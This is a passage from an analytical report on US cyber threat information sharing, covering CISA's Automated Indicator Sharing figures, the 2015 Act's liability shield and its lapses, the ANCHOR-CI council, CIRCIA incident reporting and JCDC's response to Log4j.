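The Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG) reviews AIS every two years. The yearly figures below come from the office's 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Total participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
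| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The table counts only direct participants. Other organizations receive AIS indicators through an ISAC, a security company or a service shared between agencies.

The auditors blame the loss of participants partly on poor outreach. CISA stopped promoting AIS in May 2022 without explaining why, and at least one major organization learned about the system only through its own research, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*. But half of the participants had already left by 2021, so the pause can't explain most of the fall. CISA also had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors, although that seems a weak explanation for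 why so many left in one year. The drop in 2023 may have a technical cause, since CISA shut down the first version of AIS that May and some participants may not have moved to the second.

The number of indicators has depended even more on a few contributors. CISA credited its outreach for a 162 percent rise in 2020, but DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) reported that auditors couldn't verify the totals behind that figure. CISA's staff had no direct access to the databases, and the documents they provided were incomplete and contradicted each other.

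In 2022 a federal agency that had shared about 9 million indicators stopped contributing because of unspecified security concerns about transferring information from its own system to AIS. The total number of indicators shared through AIS fell by 9.1 million that year, so its departure accounts for almost the whole drop.

Most of the recovery then came from one private contributor, a cybersecurity platform that joined in March 2024 and began forwarding what its customers contributed. It supplied 89 percent of the indicators in the public feed that year and 83 percent of those in the federal feed. DHS OIG warned that CISA relied too heavily on such partners, because the program could shrink again if one left.

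The 2024 total probably also counts many indicators twice. It adds 5.0 million in the public feed, 5.3 million in the federal feed and about 6,000 in the third feed. The new contributor's share works out to about 4.4 million in each of the two large feeds, which suggests that the same indicators went into both. Without that contributor, the public feed would have grown from about 514,000 indicators in 2023 to about 545,000 in 2024, a rise of about 6% rather than roughly tenfold.

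Agencies that receive indicators from AIS didn't see a tenfold rise either. The Department of Energy received about 181,000 in 2023 and 275,000 in 2024, while the Justice Department's total fell from about 184,000 to 123,000, according to the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General. The Treasury's main security center chose not to connect to AIS and received CISA's indicators through AlienVault, the open exchange.

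AIS costs about $1 million a month to run. In 2025 CISA told the auditors that it had no immediate plans to close the system and would finish evaluating its costs and benefits by June 2026. It also planned to make AIS part of a larger exchange and to start measuring the quality of what participants share.

### What recipients think of the indicators

For the 2022 audit, DHS OIG spoke to eight participating organizations, three of them federal. They generally said the indicators weren't consistently useful. Most lacked the context staff needed to decide what to do. Some were false positives, meaning they labeled something harmless as a threat, and staff may then investigate an attack that never happened.

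The 2025 audit is more favorable, but its evidence is weak. The auditors asked 135 participants for their views, and the ten that replied, all private organizations, found AIS useful and effective. Participants who had lost interest were probably less likely to reply, and the auditors didn't ask those who had left the program.

Some of the missing context is due to the design of AIS. The first version restricted fields that could have explained an indicator, and the department also used limits on what companies could submit to protect privacy. The second version, launched in March 2022, added CISA's ratings and more fields for context. The Commerce Department still reported that many indicators it received in 2023 and 2024 lacked context or enough information to show whether they were still relevant.

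Not all security products support the latest versions of STIX and TAXII, so an agency may receive an indicator that its tools can't use. Small agencies and companies often can describe a threat in an email but lack the staff to turn it into a STIX file.

DHS OIG checked 34 unclassified indicators and defensive measures from 2023 and 2024 and concluded that CISA's sharing was timely. The Treasury's security center, however, reported that information from CISA arrived weeks or months after the attackers had been active. These findings can both be true because the inspectors general call sharing timely if an agency passes information on as quickly as it can, even if the information was already old when the agency received it. The Treasury center also received its indicators through AlienVault, which may have caused some of the delay.

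### What researchers have measured in other feeds

Researchers have found similar problems in feeds outside AIS. *Smart Grid* (2022), a survey of research on protecting power networks, lists six measures for comparing feeds:

- Volume is the number of indicators in a feed.
- Differential contribution is what one feed contains that another doesn't.
- Exclusive contribution is what no other feed contains.
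- Latency is how late the indicators arrive.
- Accuracy is how many of the indicators really are malicious.
- Coverage is how much of the malicious activity the feed includes.

A feed can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, a feed that listed every address on the internet would have perfect coverage but very low accuracy.

*From Text to Actionable Intelligence* (2025) examined about six million STIX objects that public sources published over nine years, and found shortcomings in coverage, timeliness and data quality. It measured timeliness by comparing when someone first detected an incident with when the matching STIX objects appeared. Providers were often slow to create the objects, which fits the delays that Kodituwakku and colleagues found.

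*Proactively Detecting Threats* (2026) gives two more figures from an analysis of the same size and length. Security providers produced 2,063 unique objects a day, and about 38 percent of the objects were substantially redundant, even among those from a single provider. The paper calls the daily number inadequate for the growing threat, but the number alone doesn't show that, because 2,000 accurate warnings about current attacks could be more useful than a million old addresses. The redundancy is more informative, because it means a feed's size can greatly overstate how much information it gives a defender.

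Repetition within one provider's data doesn't mean different providers see the same things. Bouwman and colleagues found very little overlap between two leading paid feeds, which may mean at least one had poor coverage.

There is less evidence on accuracy. DHS OIG reported complaints about false positives in AIS, but not what proportion of the indicators were wrong. An error rate from another feed wouldn't establish the rate for AIS, because AIS combines contributions from many organizations with different standards.

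### Why the number of indicators says little about defense

An attacker who recompiles a program a thousand times produces a thousand different hashes. A contributor that forwards them all adds a thousand indicators to AIS from a single attack. Another contributor might help more defenders with one entry describing the method behind that attack. The large swings in AIS's totals show how easily one organization's sharing habits can outweigh everyone else's contributions.

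Most indicators also never match anything on a given network, as Tostes and colleagues found at one large company. Defenders still have to store and check them all, and some security devices have little room for them. A company that fills a firewall with old addresses from other industries may have to leave out the few that matter to it.

If an exchange judged its members by how much they shared, a company could look generous by uploading long, automatically generated lists while keeping its best discoveries to itself. *Beyond Free Riding* (2017) proposes judging contributions by whether they are correct, relevant to other members, useful for recognizing attacks, and new to the group. Timeliness also matters, because an old indicator may only help investigate a past attack.

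The content of the shared information mattered more than its volume in the response to the SolarWinds espionage campaign. Participants shared information about the malware, which CISA and a military cyber unit used to analyze different versions and trace their origins. The auditors praised this sharing in their 2022 report, even though the total number of indicators fell in 2021.

Federal agencies and companies told CISA that the volume of indicators bothered them less than the difficulty of finding those relevant to their sector. Some avoid unsorted lists and prefer smaller ones designed for their industry. In May 2024 the Treasury launched a feed for financial institutions that combines sources chosen for their needs. The Treasury's security center accepts indicators only from sources with a good record on quality and coverage, and it searches its past network data for any indicators it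 can act on. The Commerce Department uses outside software to add context to the indicators it gets from AIS.

Many security teams also rely on ordinary written reports. *Proactively Detecting Threats* cites a 2023 survey in which 69 percent of threat intelligence teams used news and media sources. These reports take longer to turn into firewall rules, but they can explain who the attackers are, what they want and how they got in.

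A better measure for AIS would be how often its indicators help someone find or stop an attack. Participants can already report seeing a known threat on their own network by submitting a STIX object called a "sighting". The auditors' yearly totals measure how much participants shared, but not how often it led to a discovery.

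## Whether legal protection changes what companies share

The liability shield removes one reason for companies to keep quiet about an attack. They have other reasons, such as embarrassment and the cost of staff time, so the shield changes a company's decision only when fear of a lawsuit was holding it back. Economists studied these incentives long before the 2015 Act, and the Act's two recent lapses provide a rough test of how much the legal protection matters.

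### Why a company might keep a warning to itself

A company that warns others about an attack does the work and takes the risks, while most of the benefit goes to the companies it warns. Each company would prefer to receive warnings without producing any, which economists call free-riding.

Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn modeled companies' incentives to share security information in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003). Each company in the model decides how much to spend on security, and what it learns can also help the companies it shares with. If they all share, each can reach the same level of security for less money, so an agreement to share makes everyone better off. But each company would do better still by taking the others' information and giving nothing back. Unless something rewards sharing or punishes refusal, the agreement breaks down and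 companies spend too little on security. Even if the agreement holds, companies that receive help cut their own spending, in some conditions so far that security gets worse.

Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose added competition for customers in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005) and reached a different conclusion about spending. In their model, a company that shares more has reason to spend more on security technology, and vice versa. Sharing is also more valuable in industries where customers can easily switch between products. Both papers are mathematical, so they can show how incentives might work but not how large they are in practice.

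A company that considers only its own interests will share a warning if:

*benefit to itself > staff time + business risk + legal risk*

This condition doesn't include the benefit to everyone else, so a company may withhold a warning that would save others a lot of money. The liability shield reduces only the legal risk, not the business risk, which includes the chance that customers or journalists learn about the breach.

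Suppose, for illustration, that a lawsuit over sharing would cost a bank $2 million without the shield and $100,000 with it, because a court would quickly dismiss the case. Suppose also that the chance of a lawsuit is 1 in 1,000 if the bank shares a file hash and 1 in 100 if it shares something more sensitive. The legal risk in the table is the chance of a lawsuit multiplied by its cost.

| What the bank could share | Benefit to the bank | Staff time | Business risk | Legal risk without shield | Legal risk with shield | Net result without shield | Net result with shield |
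|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of a malicious file | $10,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $100 | +$5,000 | +$6,900 |
| Phishing emails, including some people's names | $20,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 | $1,000 | −$10,000 | +$9,000 |
| The same emails, if the bank receives others' warnings whether or not it contributes | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 | $1,000 | −$30,000 | −$11,000 |
| An account of how the bank's own mistake let the intruders in | $20,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 | $1,000 | −$60,000 | −$41,000 |

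The bank shares the hash with or without the shield. It shares the phishing emails only if it has the shield and sharing them brings it some benefit. If it can free-ride, it withholds them even with the shield, and even if they would save 200 other banks $5,000 each. It withholds the account of its own mistake even with the shield, because the business risk alone is larger than the benefit.

Other measures could change those last two decisions. An ISAC that cut off members who never contributed would give the free-riding bank a reason to share. Hiding the bank's name would reduce the business risk of admitting a mistake, as would the 2015 Act's exemption from public-records requests and its limits on how regulators can use the information. The Act's protections together could therefore encourage more sharing than the shield alone.

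Companies also act on their lawyers' estimates of the legal risk, and those estimates may be much too high. Before the Act, Nolan found that companies had trouble estimating the risk at all. A clear law could therefore increase sharing even if hardly anyone would have sued without it.

If this account is right, a lapse in the Act should have little effect on the sharing of hashes and a larger effect on the sharing of emails, network logs and other material that might contain personal details. The total number of indicators shared might barely change, because software can produce hashes and addresses in huge quantities.

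### What happened when the Act lapsed

The Act first expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress has since extended it through short-term government funding laws.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | The Act expires |
| November 12, 2025 | Congress revives it until January 30, 2026 |
| January 30, 2026 | The Act expires again |
| February 3, 2026 | Congress revives it until September 30 |
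| September 2026 | Congress extends it to December 11, before the September deadline |
| December 8, 2026 | House members introduce a bill that would extend it again |

These dates show only two lapses, of 43 days and four days, but Matishak (2026) writes in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* that the law has lapsed "a handful of times".

The September extension was part of a spending package (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The House passed the package 370 to 48, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump signs bill to avert government shutdown before midterm elections*. That margin is weak evidence of support for the Act itself, because a vote against the package was also a vote against funding the government.

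The December bill would fund the government until March 19, 2027 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520*, 2026). Matishak reports that the bill would also extend the 2015 Act. House members introduced it three days before the Act was due to expire, and the December 11 deadline stands unless both chambers pass the bill and the president signs it.

Industry groups have warned throughout that sharing depends on the Act. On November 1, 2026, 35 of them, including the Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable, asked Congress for a ten-year renewal. They argued that AI can now find and exploit software flaws so quickly that defenders have to share faster too. "That speed depends on the legal certainty CISA 2015 provides," they wrote, according to Starks. The passages Starks quotes include no example of a company withholding a warning during a lapse.

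Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group through which companies exchange threat intelligence. In October 2026, he told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing despite the lack of a long-term renewal. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged other organizations from starting to share or from sharing more.

Daniel wants Congress to renew the Act, so he had no obvious reason to play down the damage. But his remark is weak evidence of how the lapses affected sharing. The Act was out of force for only 47 of the 374 days between its first expiry and the publication of his comments, and sharing may have continued largely because Congress kept restoring the protections. The members of his alliance had also already decided to share and built the systems to do it, so they were probably among the companies least likely to stop.

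The lapses were also short enough that a company could wait to see what Congress did. The Act's expiry clause keeps its protections in force for sharing that took place before a lapse. A company that kept sharing during a lapse took a legal risk, but it could hope that Congress would protect it retroactively, as one Senate bill proposed. A large company could hardly change its policy in four days, and outsiders would be even less likely to notice a change in that time.

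Even if sharing had clearly fallen in October 2025, the expiry of the Act might not have been the cause. Government funding ran out at the same time, and the resulting shutdown disrupted the agencies that receive and send warnings. Daniel also said that CISA had issued fewer alerts over the year, which he attributed to cuts to its staff and funding. DHS OIG's published yearly AIS totals end in 2024, so they don't cover either lapse.

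The older AIS figures do show that legal protection alone isn't enough to make organizations share. Participation fell sharply from 2020 to 2023, even though the Act stayed in force and its protection didn't change. The figures don't show that the protection is unnecessary, since even fewer organizations might have taken part without it.

Daniel's point about newcomers may matter more than the lapses. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a company would spend $100,000 on legal advice and software to join an exchange, and would gain $30,000 a year as long as the Act protected it. With a ten-year renewal, the company would recover the $100,000 in a little over three years. An extension from December 11 to March 19 guarantees only 98 days of protection, during which the company would gain about $8,000. It might reasonably wait, and its decision would not appear in a count of existing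 participants.

There is little evidence so far that sharing collapses as soon as the Act lapses, though the evidence is compatible with a slower loss of new participants and sensitive material. An ISAC could test this by comparing what its members sent before, during and after the 43-day lapse. Legal risk would be a likely explanation if emails and network logs fell while the number of hashes held steady, whereas the shutdown would be more likely if everything fell together.

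### Why long-term renewal is stuck

Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee until Democrats take control in January 2027, still insists on his free-speech amendment. He told Roll Call that the amendment would make it illegal for the government to send the FBI to Twitter's headquarters or threaten Facebook to restrict speech. He said he had discussed it several times with Gary Peters without making progress.

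Paul's opponents answer that the Act has nothing to do with those contacts. Trump administration officials also want a straightforward renewal, although they share some of Paul's complaints about CISA under President Biden. The Trump administration says it has cracked down on the agency's disinformation work, while the Biden administration said that work had already ended, according to Starks.

Letting the 2015 Act expire wouldn't stop officials from contacting social media companies, because they don't need the Act to do so. Paul could fairly argue that a future administration might start again, and that only a law would prevent it. The threat of expiry gives him bargaining power, but the delay hurts the companies that rely on the Act.

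Several proposals would settle the matter for longer than a few months:

| Proposal | How long it would last | Other changes | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters's first bill | Through fiscal year 2035 | None | No long-term renewal has got past Paul's committee |
| Peters's second bill, from the fall 2025 shutdown | Through fiscal year 2035 | Protects sharing during the lapse retroactively and renames the law | No long-term renewal has got past Paul's committee |
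| Bill by Representative Andrew Garbarino | Through 2035 | Makes selected changes and renames the law | The House Homeland Security Committee approved it unanimously in 2025, but the full House hadn't voted by October 2026 |
| House version of the 2027 defense policy bill | Ten years | Part of a much larger bill | The Senate version has no such extension |

Peters's second bill would rename the Act the "Protecting America from Cyber Threats Act", which would at least stop people from confusing it with the agency. Daniel has suggested a compromise in which Congress renews the current text for a medium term, giving lawmakers time to update it for AI.

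Matishak reports that Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat who co-sponsored Peters's first bill, is likely to lead the committee from January. An extension to March 19 would therefore give the new committee about ten weeks to work on a longer one. Paul could still object as an individual senator, but he would no longer control the committee's agenda.

### What companies lost with the advisory council

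In 2025 companies also lost a formal place to discuss threats with the government. Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, closed the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, where infrastructure companies met with agencies such as CISA and the FBI, as part of wider cuts to advisory bodies. Infrastructure operators felt blindsided, and many lost access to threat intelligence and security support they relied on, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*.

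On July 1, 2026, the department launched a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026) describes the gap as more than a year without a formal framework for government and industry to coordinate.

Some in industry believe that ANCHOR-CI offers less legal protection than the council it replaces. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, which summarizes a Health SystemCIO article, reports that the old council gave participants liability protection and let executives talk without antitrust or regulatory exposure, and that the filing for ANCHOR-CI leaves this protection out.

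The Department of Homeland Security's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council* (2006), the official notice that created the old council, contains no such protection. It did exempt the council from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires groups that advise the government to hold open meetings and publish their papers. These groups must also give 15 days' notice before closing a meeting to the public, which would make it hard to discuss an attack in progress. The law has exceptions for sensitive subjects, but the department feared lawsuits over whether they applied.

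The exemption therefore protected the council's discussions from forced disclosure. The notice grants no immunity if a customer sues a member over what that member said, or if competitors use a meeting to fix prices, and it doesn't stop a regulator at a meeting from acting on what it hears.

Officials may have given companies further assurances during the council's remaining 19 years, but immunity from private lawsuits would normally require an act of Congress. The department created the council under section 871 of the Homeland Security Act, which lets the secretary set up advisory committees and exempt them from the open-meetings law. CISA's *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2024) still gave section 871 as part of the council's legal basis, and cited no law that would provide immunity.

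ANCHOR-CI has the same exemption. The 2006 notice shows that the old council had it from the start, although CyberScoop presents it as a key difference between the two bodies. In this respect, ANCHOR-CI restores what companies had before.

Executives may have attributed the 2015 Act's protections to the council because the Act could cover some of what they exchanged at its meetings. The Act's antitrust exemption applies wherever two banks exchange indicators, including at a council meeting. Its liability shield is less certain to apply there, because an executive who first describes an attack aloud to the FBI probably hasn't used the Department of Homeland Security's channel.

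The mistake could still affect what companies share. If executives spoke freely because they thought the council protected them from lawsuits, they may say less in ANCHOR-CI now that they think they lack that protection. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, says industry leaders relied on the old council's protections to speak candidly. He says the government must address the legal risks that keep companies quiet. If Congress wants these conversations to have immunity, it will probably have to create that immunity, because reviving the old charter wouldn't provide it.

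ANCHOR-CI is broader than its predecessor in other ways. Edwards (2026), in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*, describes four types of council: those for official infrastructure sectors, those for threats that affect several sectors, those for regions, and those for industries that span more than one official sector or don't fit any. ANCHOR-CI has an initial term of two years, which the secretary can extend.

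### Requiring companies to report

The government can also require reporting. Congress did this for serious incidents in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). Until then, the government had relied on voluntary cooperation, which left it with limited information about major attacks such as SolarWinds and the attack on Colonial Pipeline, a fuel company, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026).

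A legal duty to report can make companies share information that they would withhold even with the liability shield. In the illustrative example, the bank would lose $41,000 by describing its own mistake, even with the shield. It would still report the mistake if it expected to lose more by staying silent. It is unclear how much a company would lose by staying silent under CIRCIA. CISA can act only if it suspects that an incident took place. It can then ask the company for information, then issue a subpoena, and then refer the case to the attorney general, who can sue.

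Congress gave companies legal protection even when it required them to report. CIRCIA bars lawsuits based solely on a company's submission of a required report and exempts those reports from public-records requests.

The duty hasn't taken effect because CISA hasn't issued the final rule on who must report and what they must report. CISA published a proposal in April 2024, then missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and a later target of September 2026. It sent the final rule to the White House for review on October 1, and the review was still pending on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). For now, only civilian federal agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

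Once the rule takes effect, covered companies will have 72 hours to report an incident after they reasonably believe it has happened, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The text of the final rule isn't public. Companies commenting on the proposal questioned how many organizations it covered, which incidents would trigger a report, and how it would fit with other reporting duties, according to the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026).

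The complaint about other reporting duties is well founded. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, cites a government count showing that 22 federal agencies require reports and only three of them accept another agency's form. A company in the middle of an attack may have to describe it several times, using staff who could be working to stop it. In Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026), Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, says that "a lot of attention" has gone into fitting the new rule around existing requirements.

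Healey argues that attempts to combine these requirements will fail until the government decides what it needs each report for. To warn the next victim, an agency needs a server address within hours, even if the rest of the report is incomplete, but it can wait months for an accurate figure on how much ransomware costs the economy. A single form with one deadline would probably serve one of these purposes badly.

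Even a well-designed rule would replace only part of voluntary sharing. The reports go to the government, so filing one doesn't warn a bank's rivals, who depend on CISA to pass on anything useful. The 72-hour limit may also be too long for an attack that spreads within a day. A duty to report serious incidents doesn't cover the suspicious login or failed break-in that could have warned others earlier, so companies will still have to decide whether to share those.

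CISA is meanwhile trying to learn more from voluntary reports. On November 9 it introduced a form with more detailed questions about the type of incident and the attackers' techniques. The agency hopes the answers will help it recognize when apparently separate incidents belong to the same campaign. CISA didn't say in its announcement whether companies will use the same form once reporting becomes compulsory.

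## How the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative plans and responds

Members of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) take on more than companies that only send CISA indicators or incident reports. They are supposed to agree before an attack on who will do what, and then respond to it together. Most of the praise for JCDC concerns two emergencies, the Log4j software flaw of December 2021 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, while most of the complaints are about how it runs the rest of the time.

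### The office Congress created

In the defense authorization act for 2021, Congress set up a Joint Cyber Planning Office inside CISA to write plans for defending against cyberattacks. The law requires the office to write them with companies "to the greatest extent practicable", particularly where companies are better placed than the government to stop an attack. A cloud provider, for example, can switch off a server that hackers have rented from it.

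The plans must also cover, where appropriate, retaliation by foreign hackers for an American cyber operation. An electric utility, for example, wouldn't normally know about such an operation, so it would depend on the government to warn it.

By law, the office includes representatives of the Department of Homeland Security, the Justice Department, the FBI, the NSA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the military's Cyber Command. Congress told the office to consult regularly with companies, ISACs, and state and local governments, but it didn't make companies part of the office. Company "membership" is therefore CISA's own arrangement, and CISA decides who gets it.

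The section gives CISA no power to make companies carry out a plan, and it doesn't protect those that do from lawsuits. The 2015 Act wouldn't fully protect them either, because its liability shield doesn't cover defensive measures, such as blocking a suspicious network as part of a JCDC plan.

CISA (2021) launched JCDC on August 5, 2021, and named nine companies as its first industry partners. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft run cloud services; AT&T, Lumen and Verizon run telecommunications networks; and CrowdStrike, FireEye Mandiant and Palo Alto Networks sell security products. All nine can see attacks on many customers at once. The partners were to work first on ransomware and incidents at cloud providers.

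JCDC had 321 partner organizations by May 2024, with direct representation from 12 critical infrastructure sectors, according to the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee's *Optimizing CISA's Cyber Operational Collaboration Platform* (2024).

### What members give and get

Any critical infrastructure organization can ask to join JCDC, as can others with cybersecurity expertise and a useful view of attacks, according to CISA's *JCDC FAQs*. CISA expects members to share what they know and add to what others share. It also expects them to send people who do technical work, such as analyzing threats or responding to incidents, because JCDC isn't meant for debating policy. Membership doesn't help a company win federal contracts, and CISA doesn't endorse members' products.

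In return, a member's analysts can talk directly to analysts at CISA and other companies and help write official warnings. CISA shared 254 publications with members and international partners in 2023, according to CISA's *JCDC Success Stories*. JCDC also exchanges information with more than 100 cyber defense organizations abroad, so a member may hear about an attack that hasn't yet reached the United States.

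Members mark what they submit with Traffic Light Protocol colors, and CISA works out with the submitter who else may see it. Members can also get the 2015 Act's protections if they meet its conditions. However, JCDC often uses the messaging service Slack, and a Slack message to an agency might not count as using the Department of Homeland Security's channel. To keep the liability shield, a cautious company could email the indicators to CISA before discussing them on Slack.

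### Writing a plan before an attack

JCDC chooses its most important plans once a year. For 2024 it chose three broad areas: sophisticated, persistent hacking groups, basic security standards, and the risks of new technology. CISA's published descriptions, including CISA's original fact sheet, suggest roughly this sequence:

1. Agencies and companies agree on which risks matter most.
2. CISA forms a group for one of those risks, choosing organizations for their relevant expertise. Most groups have no more than 20 organizations, and many are much smaller.
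3. The group works out what each participant can do and what it needs from the others.
4. It writes a plan, including who can activate it and how the participants will coordinate.
5. The participants rehearse the plan in an exercise and correct its weaknesses.
6. CISA, other agencies and companies each carry out their parts, and CISA usually shares the results more widely.

One published plan covers remote monitoring and management software, which lets an IT contractor control its customers' computers from a distance. An intruder who breaks into one contractor can use the software to reach all of that contractor's customers. The software's maker can fix its flaws, the contractor can restrict who uses it, and a security company may notice someone misusing it. No one of them can do all three, so they have good reason to plan together.

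JCDC also writes crisis plans for emergencies that are already developing. Clayton Romans, JCDC's associate director, said in 2024 that his staff had learned to plan from the Defense Department and the Federal Emergency Management Agency, according to The Record's *CISA advisors urge changes to JCDC's goals, operations, membership criteria*.

CISA's *JCDC Resources* also lists a guide to handling incidents at water utilities and work on open source software in industrial equipment. These documents show that the planning groups finished something, but they are weak evidence that the planning made anyone safer, because a company can help write a plan and then not follow it.

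### Running a shared channel during an attack

JCDC keeps some permanent Slack channels for particular industries. It opens others for a single problem and closes them afterward, and it can set up smaller ones for sensitive work. CISA also sends members emails and posts material on a Department of Homeland Security website, but these mostly carry information in one direction.

According to CISA, members used such a channel in July 2023, when hackers were exploiting a flaw in Citrix's NetScaler devices, which manage access to an organization's network. Mandiant, IBM and other members told CISA what the intruders did once inside and shared indicators of compromise and ways to detect the intrusions. CISA combined these reports and passed them to federal, state, local and foreign governments. That prompted members to send more technical details, which CISA used to update its public advisory.

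A year earlier, after hackers broke into an Albanian government agency, the agency gave JCDC samples of the malware and let JCDC share them with trusted companies, which sent back their analysis. JCDC also put Albania in touch with Twitter and Discord so that the platforms could remove material the hackers had posted.

Both accounts come from a list of successes that CISA compiled itself. There is a more detailed, and somewhat more independent, account of Log4j.

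### The Log4j flaw of December 2021

Log4j is a free component that programs use to record events such as failed logins. In 2013 its volunteer developers accepted a feature that let it look up data on other machines, but the feature lacked enough protection against misuse. For example, an attacker could type specially written text into a login box, and if the program recorded that text, Log4j could fetch software from the attacker's server and run it.

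Developers had built Log4j into thousands of other products, and no one had a list of its users. Many organizations didn't know whether they had it. The account below comes from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022).

| Date in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 24 | An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba emails the Apache Software Foundation, the nonprofit that supports Log4j, with a description of the flaw and a demonstration |
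| December 5–6 | Apache adds a repair to its public code and prepares a test version |
| December 9 | A Chinese security company posts about the flaw on WeChat, and Twitter users report attacks |
| December 10 | Apache releases the repaired version, and CISA urges everyone to install it or protect their systems in other ways |
| December 13 | CISA opens a website with guidance and a public list of affected products |
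| December 14 | The internet company Cloudflare counts 400 attempted attacks per second |
| December 17 | CISA gives civilian federal agencies two weeks to deal with the flaw |
| December 22 | CISA, the FBI, the NSA and agencies in four other countries publish a joint advisory |

When JCDC was four months old, CISA opened two Slack channels, one for federal agencies and one where members and other large technology companies exchanged indicators, attack techniques and analysis. Members sent 17 analyses to CISA days before publishing them. They also sent material that they never published, which CISA used to improve its own guidance. One member told the board that the channels carried useful information in both directions, especially early on.

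Security teams needed that information quickly. One technology company saw a surge of scanning for vulnerable systems less than two hours after the flaw became public. Researchers then found more flaws in Log4j, so organizations that had just patched it had to patch it again. One federal department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks.

### What JCDC added to the Log4j response

Much of the response didn't depend on JCDC. The table compares what happened with what probably would have happened without it.

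| What happened | Without JCDC |
|---|---|
| Apache learned of the flaw and repaired it | The same, because Alibaba's engineer reported the flaw directly to Apache |
| Security teams learned about the flaw | Much the same, because many first heard about it on social media |
| CISA received 17 analyses early | CISA would have received them days later |
| CISA received analysis that companies never published | CISA would probably have received less, though some companies might have contacted it directly |
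| CISA published a list of affected products | Probably similar, because the researcher Kevin Beaumont, the Dutch cyber agency and many other researchers contributed |
| CISA ordered federal agencies to act | The same, because CISA's power to do so doesn't come from JCDC |

JCDC's clearest contribution was therefore to give CISA a head start of several days on part of the analysis. Several days is a long time when attackers need only hours, but the value of the head start depends on what CISA did with the information. The board found that people trusted and used CISA's guidance, but it did not measure how many break-ins the guidance prevented.

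Attackers also exploited Log4j less than many experts had predicted, and by July 2022 the board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw. No one had reliable figures on how many attacks succeeded, so it is unclear whether JCDC deserves credit. The organizations that responded best already knew where they used Log4j, which they couldn't have learned from a Slack channel.

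The board had some reason to be generous to CISA. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, commissioned the review, and CISA supplied resources for it. The figure of 17 analyses came from a CISA official. But the board also heard from companies, and several people it interviewed called JCDC an important catalyst for sharing.

### Warnings around the invasion of Ukraine

In early 2022, American officials feared that Russia would attack computer networks in the United States as well as in Ukraine. CISA ran a public campaign, Shields Up, urging American organizations to prepare. Companies and agencies also privately shared intelligence through JCDC almost as soon as they received it. People who briefed the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee two years later singled out this sharing as a success that JCDC should build on.

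JCDC's effect is harder to identify here than in the Log4j case. Companies with customers in Ukraine had their own reasons to look for Russian attacks and publish what they found. Microsoft, for instance, publicly described data-destroying software on Ukrainian computers in January 2022, more than a month before the invasion. JCDC may still have helped by letting analysts compare unfinished findings and ask officials about them. In its report, the committee praised the exchange in general terms but didn't name an attack it stopped or a warning that came sooner because of it.

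In both cases, everyone knew what the emergency was and had a strong reason to help. Keeping 321 organizations contributing is harder when nothing so urgent is happening.

### Complaints from members, and CISA's replies

Politico's *Washington recruited private hackers for help* cites five security professionals from outside the government who said that, by early 2024, they and many colleagues had stopped contributing to JCDC or were doing much less. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, an analyst at the security company SentinelOne, said JCDC "has been dead for a while now". Members complained that JCDC was badly managed, acted slowly on their tips and had too few technical experts. CyberScoop reported concerns that it also had too many lawyers, and quoted Brian Harrell, a former homeland security official, who called it a "cool-club for vendors".

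Five people can't represent more than 300 organizations, and unhappy people are more likely to talk to a reporter. But JCDC depends on a fairly small number of skilled analysts, so losing even a few could matter despite its large membership. Some of their discontent also came from politics rather than how JCDC worked. Conservatives were attacking CISA over its earlier efforts against election disinformation, and some researchers no longer wanted to be associated with the agency.

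The complaint about tips is serious because members are supposed to get something back. An analyst who reports a suspicious server and hears nothing can't tell whether CISA warned anyone, already knew about it or never read the message. After a few such reports, the analyst may decide that reporting isn't worth the time. Members described a much better exchange during Log4j and the invasion of Ukraine, which suggests that CISA could respond quickly in an emergency but struggled to do so day to day.

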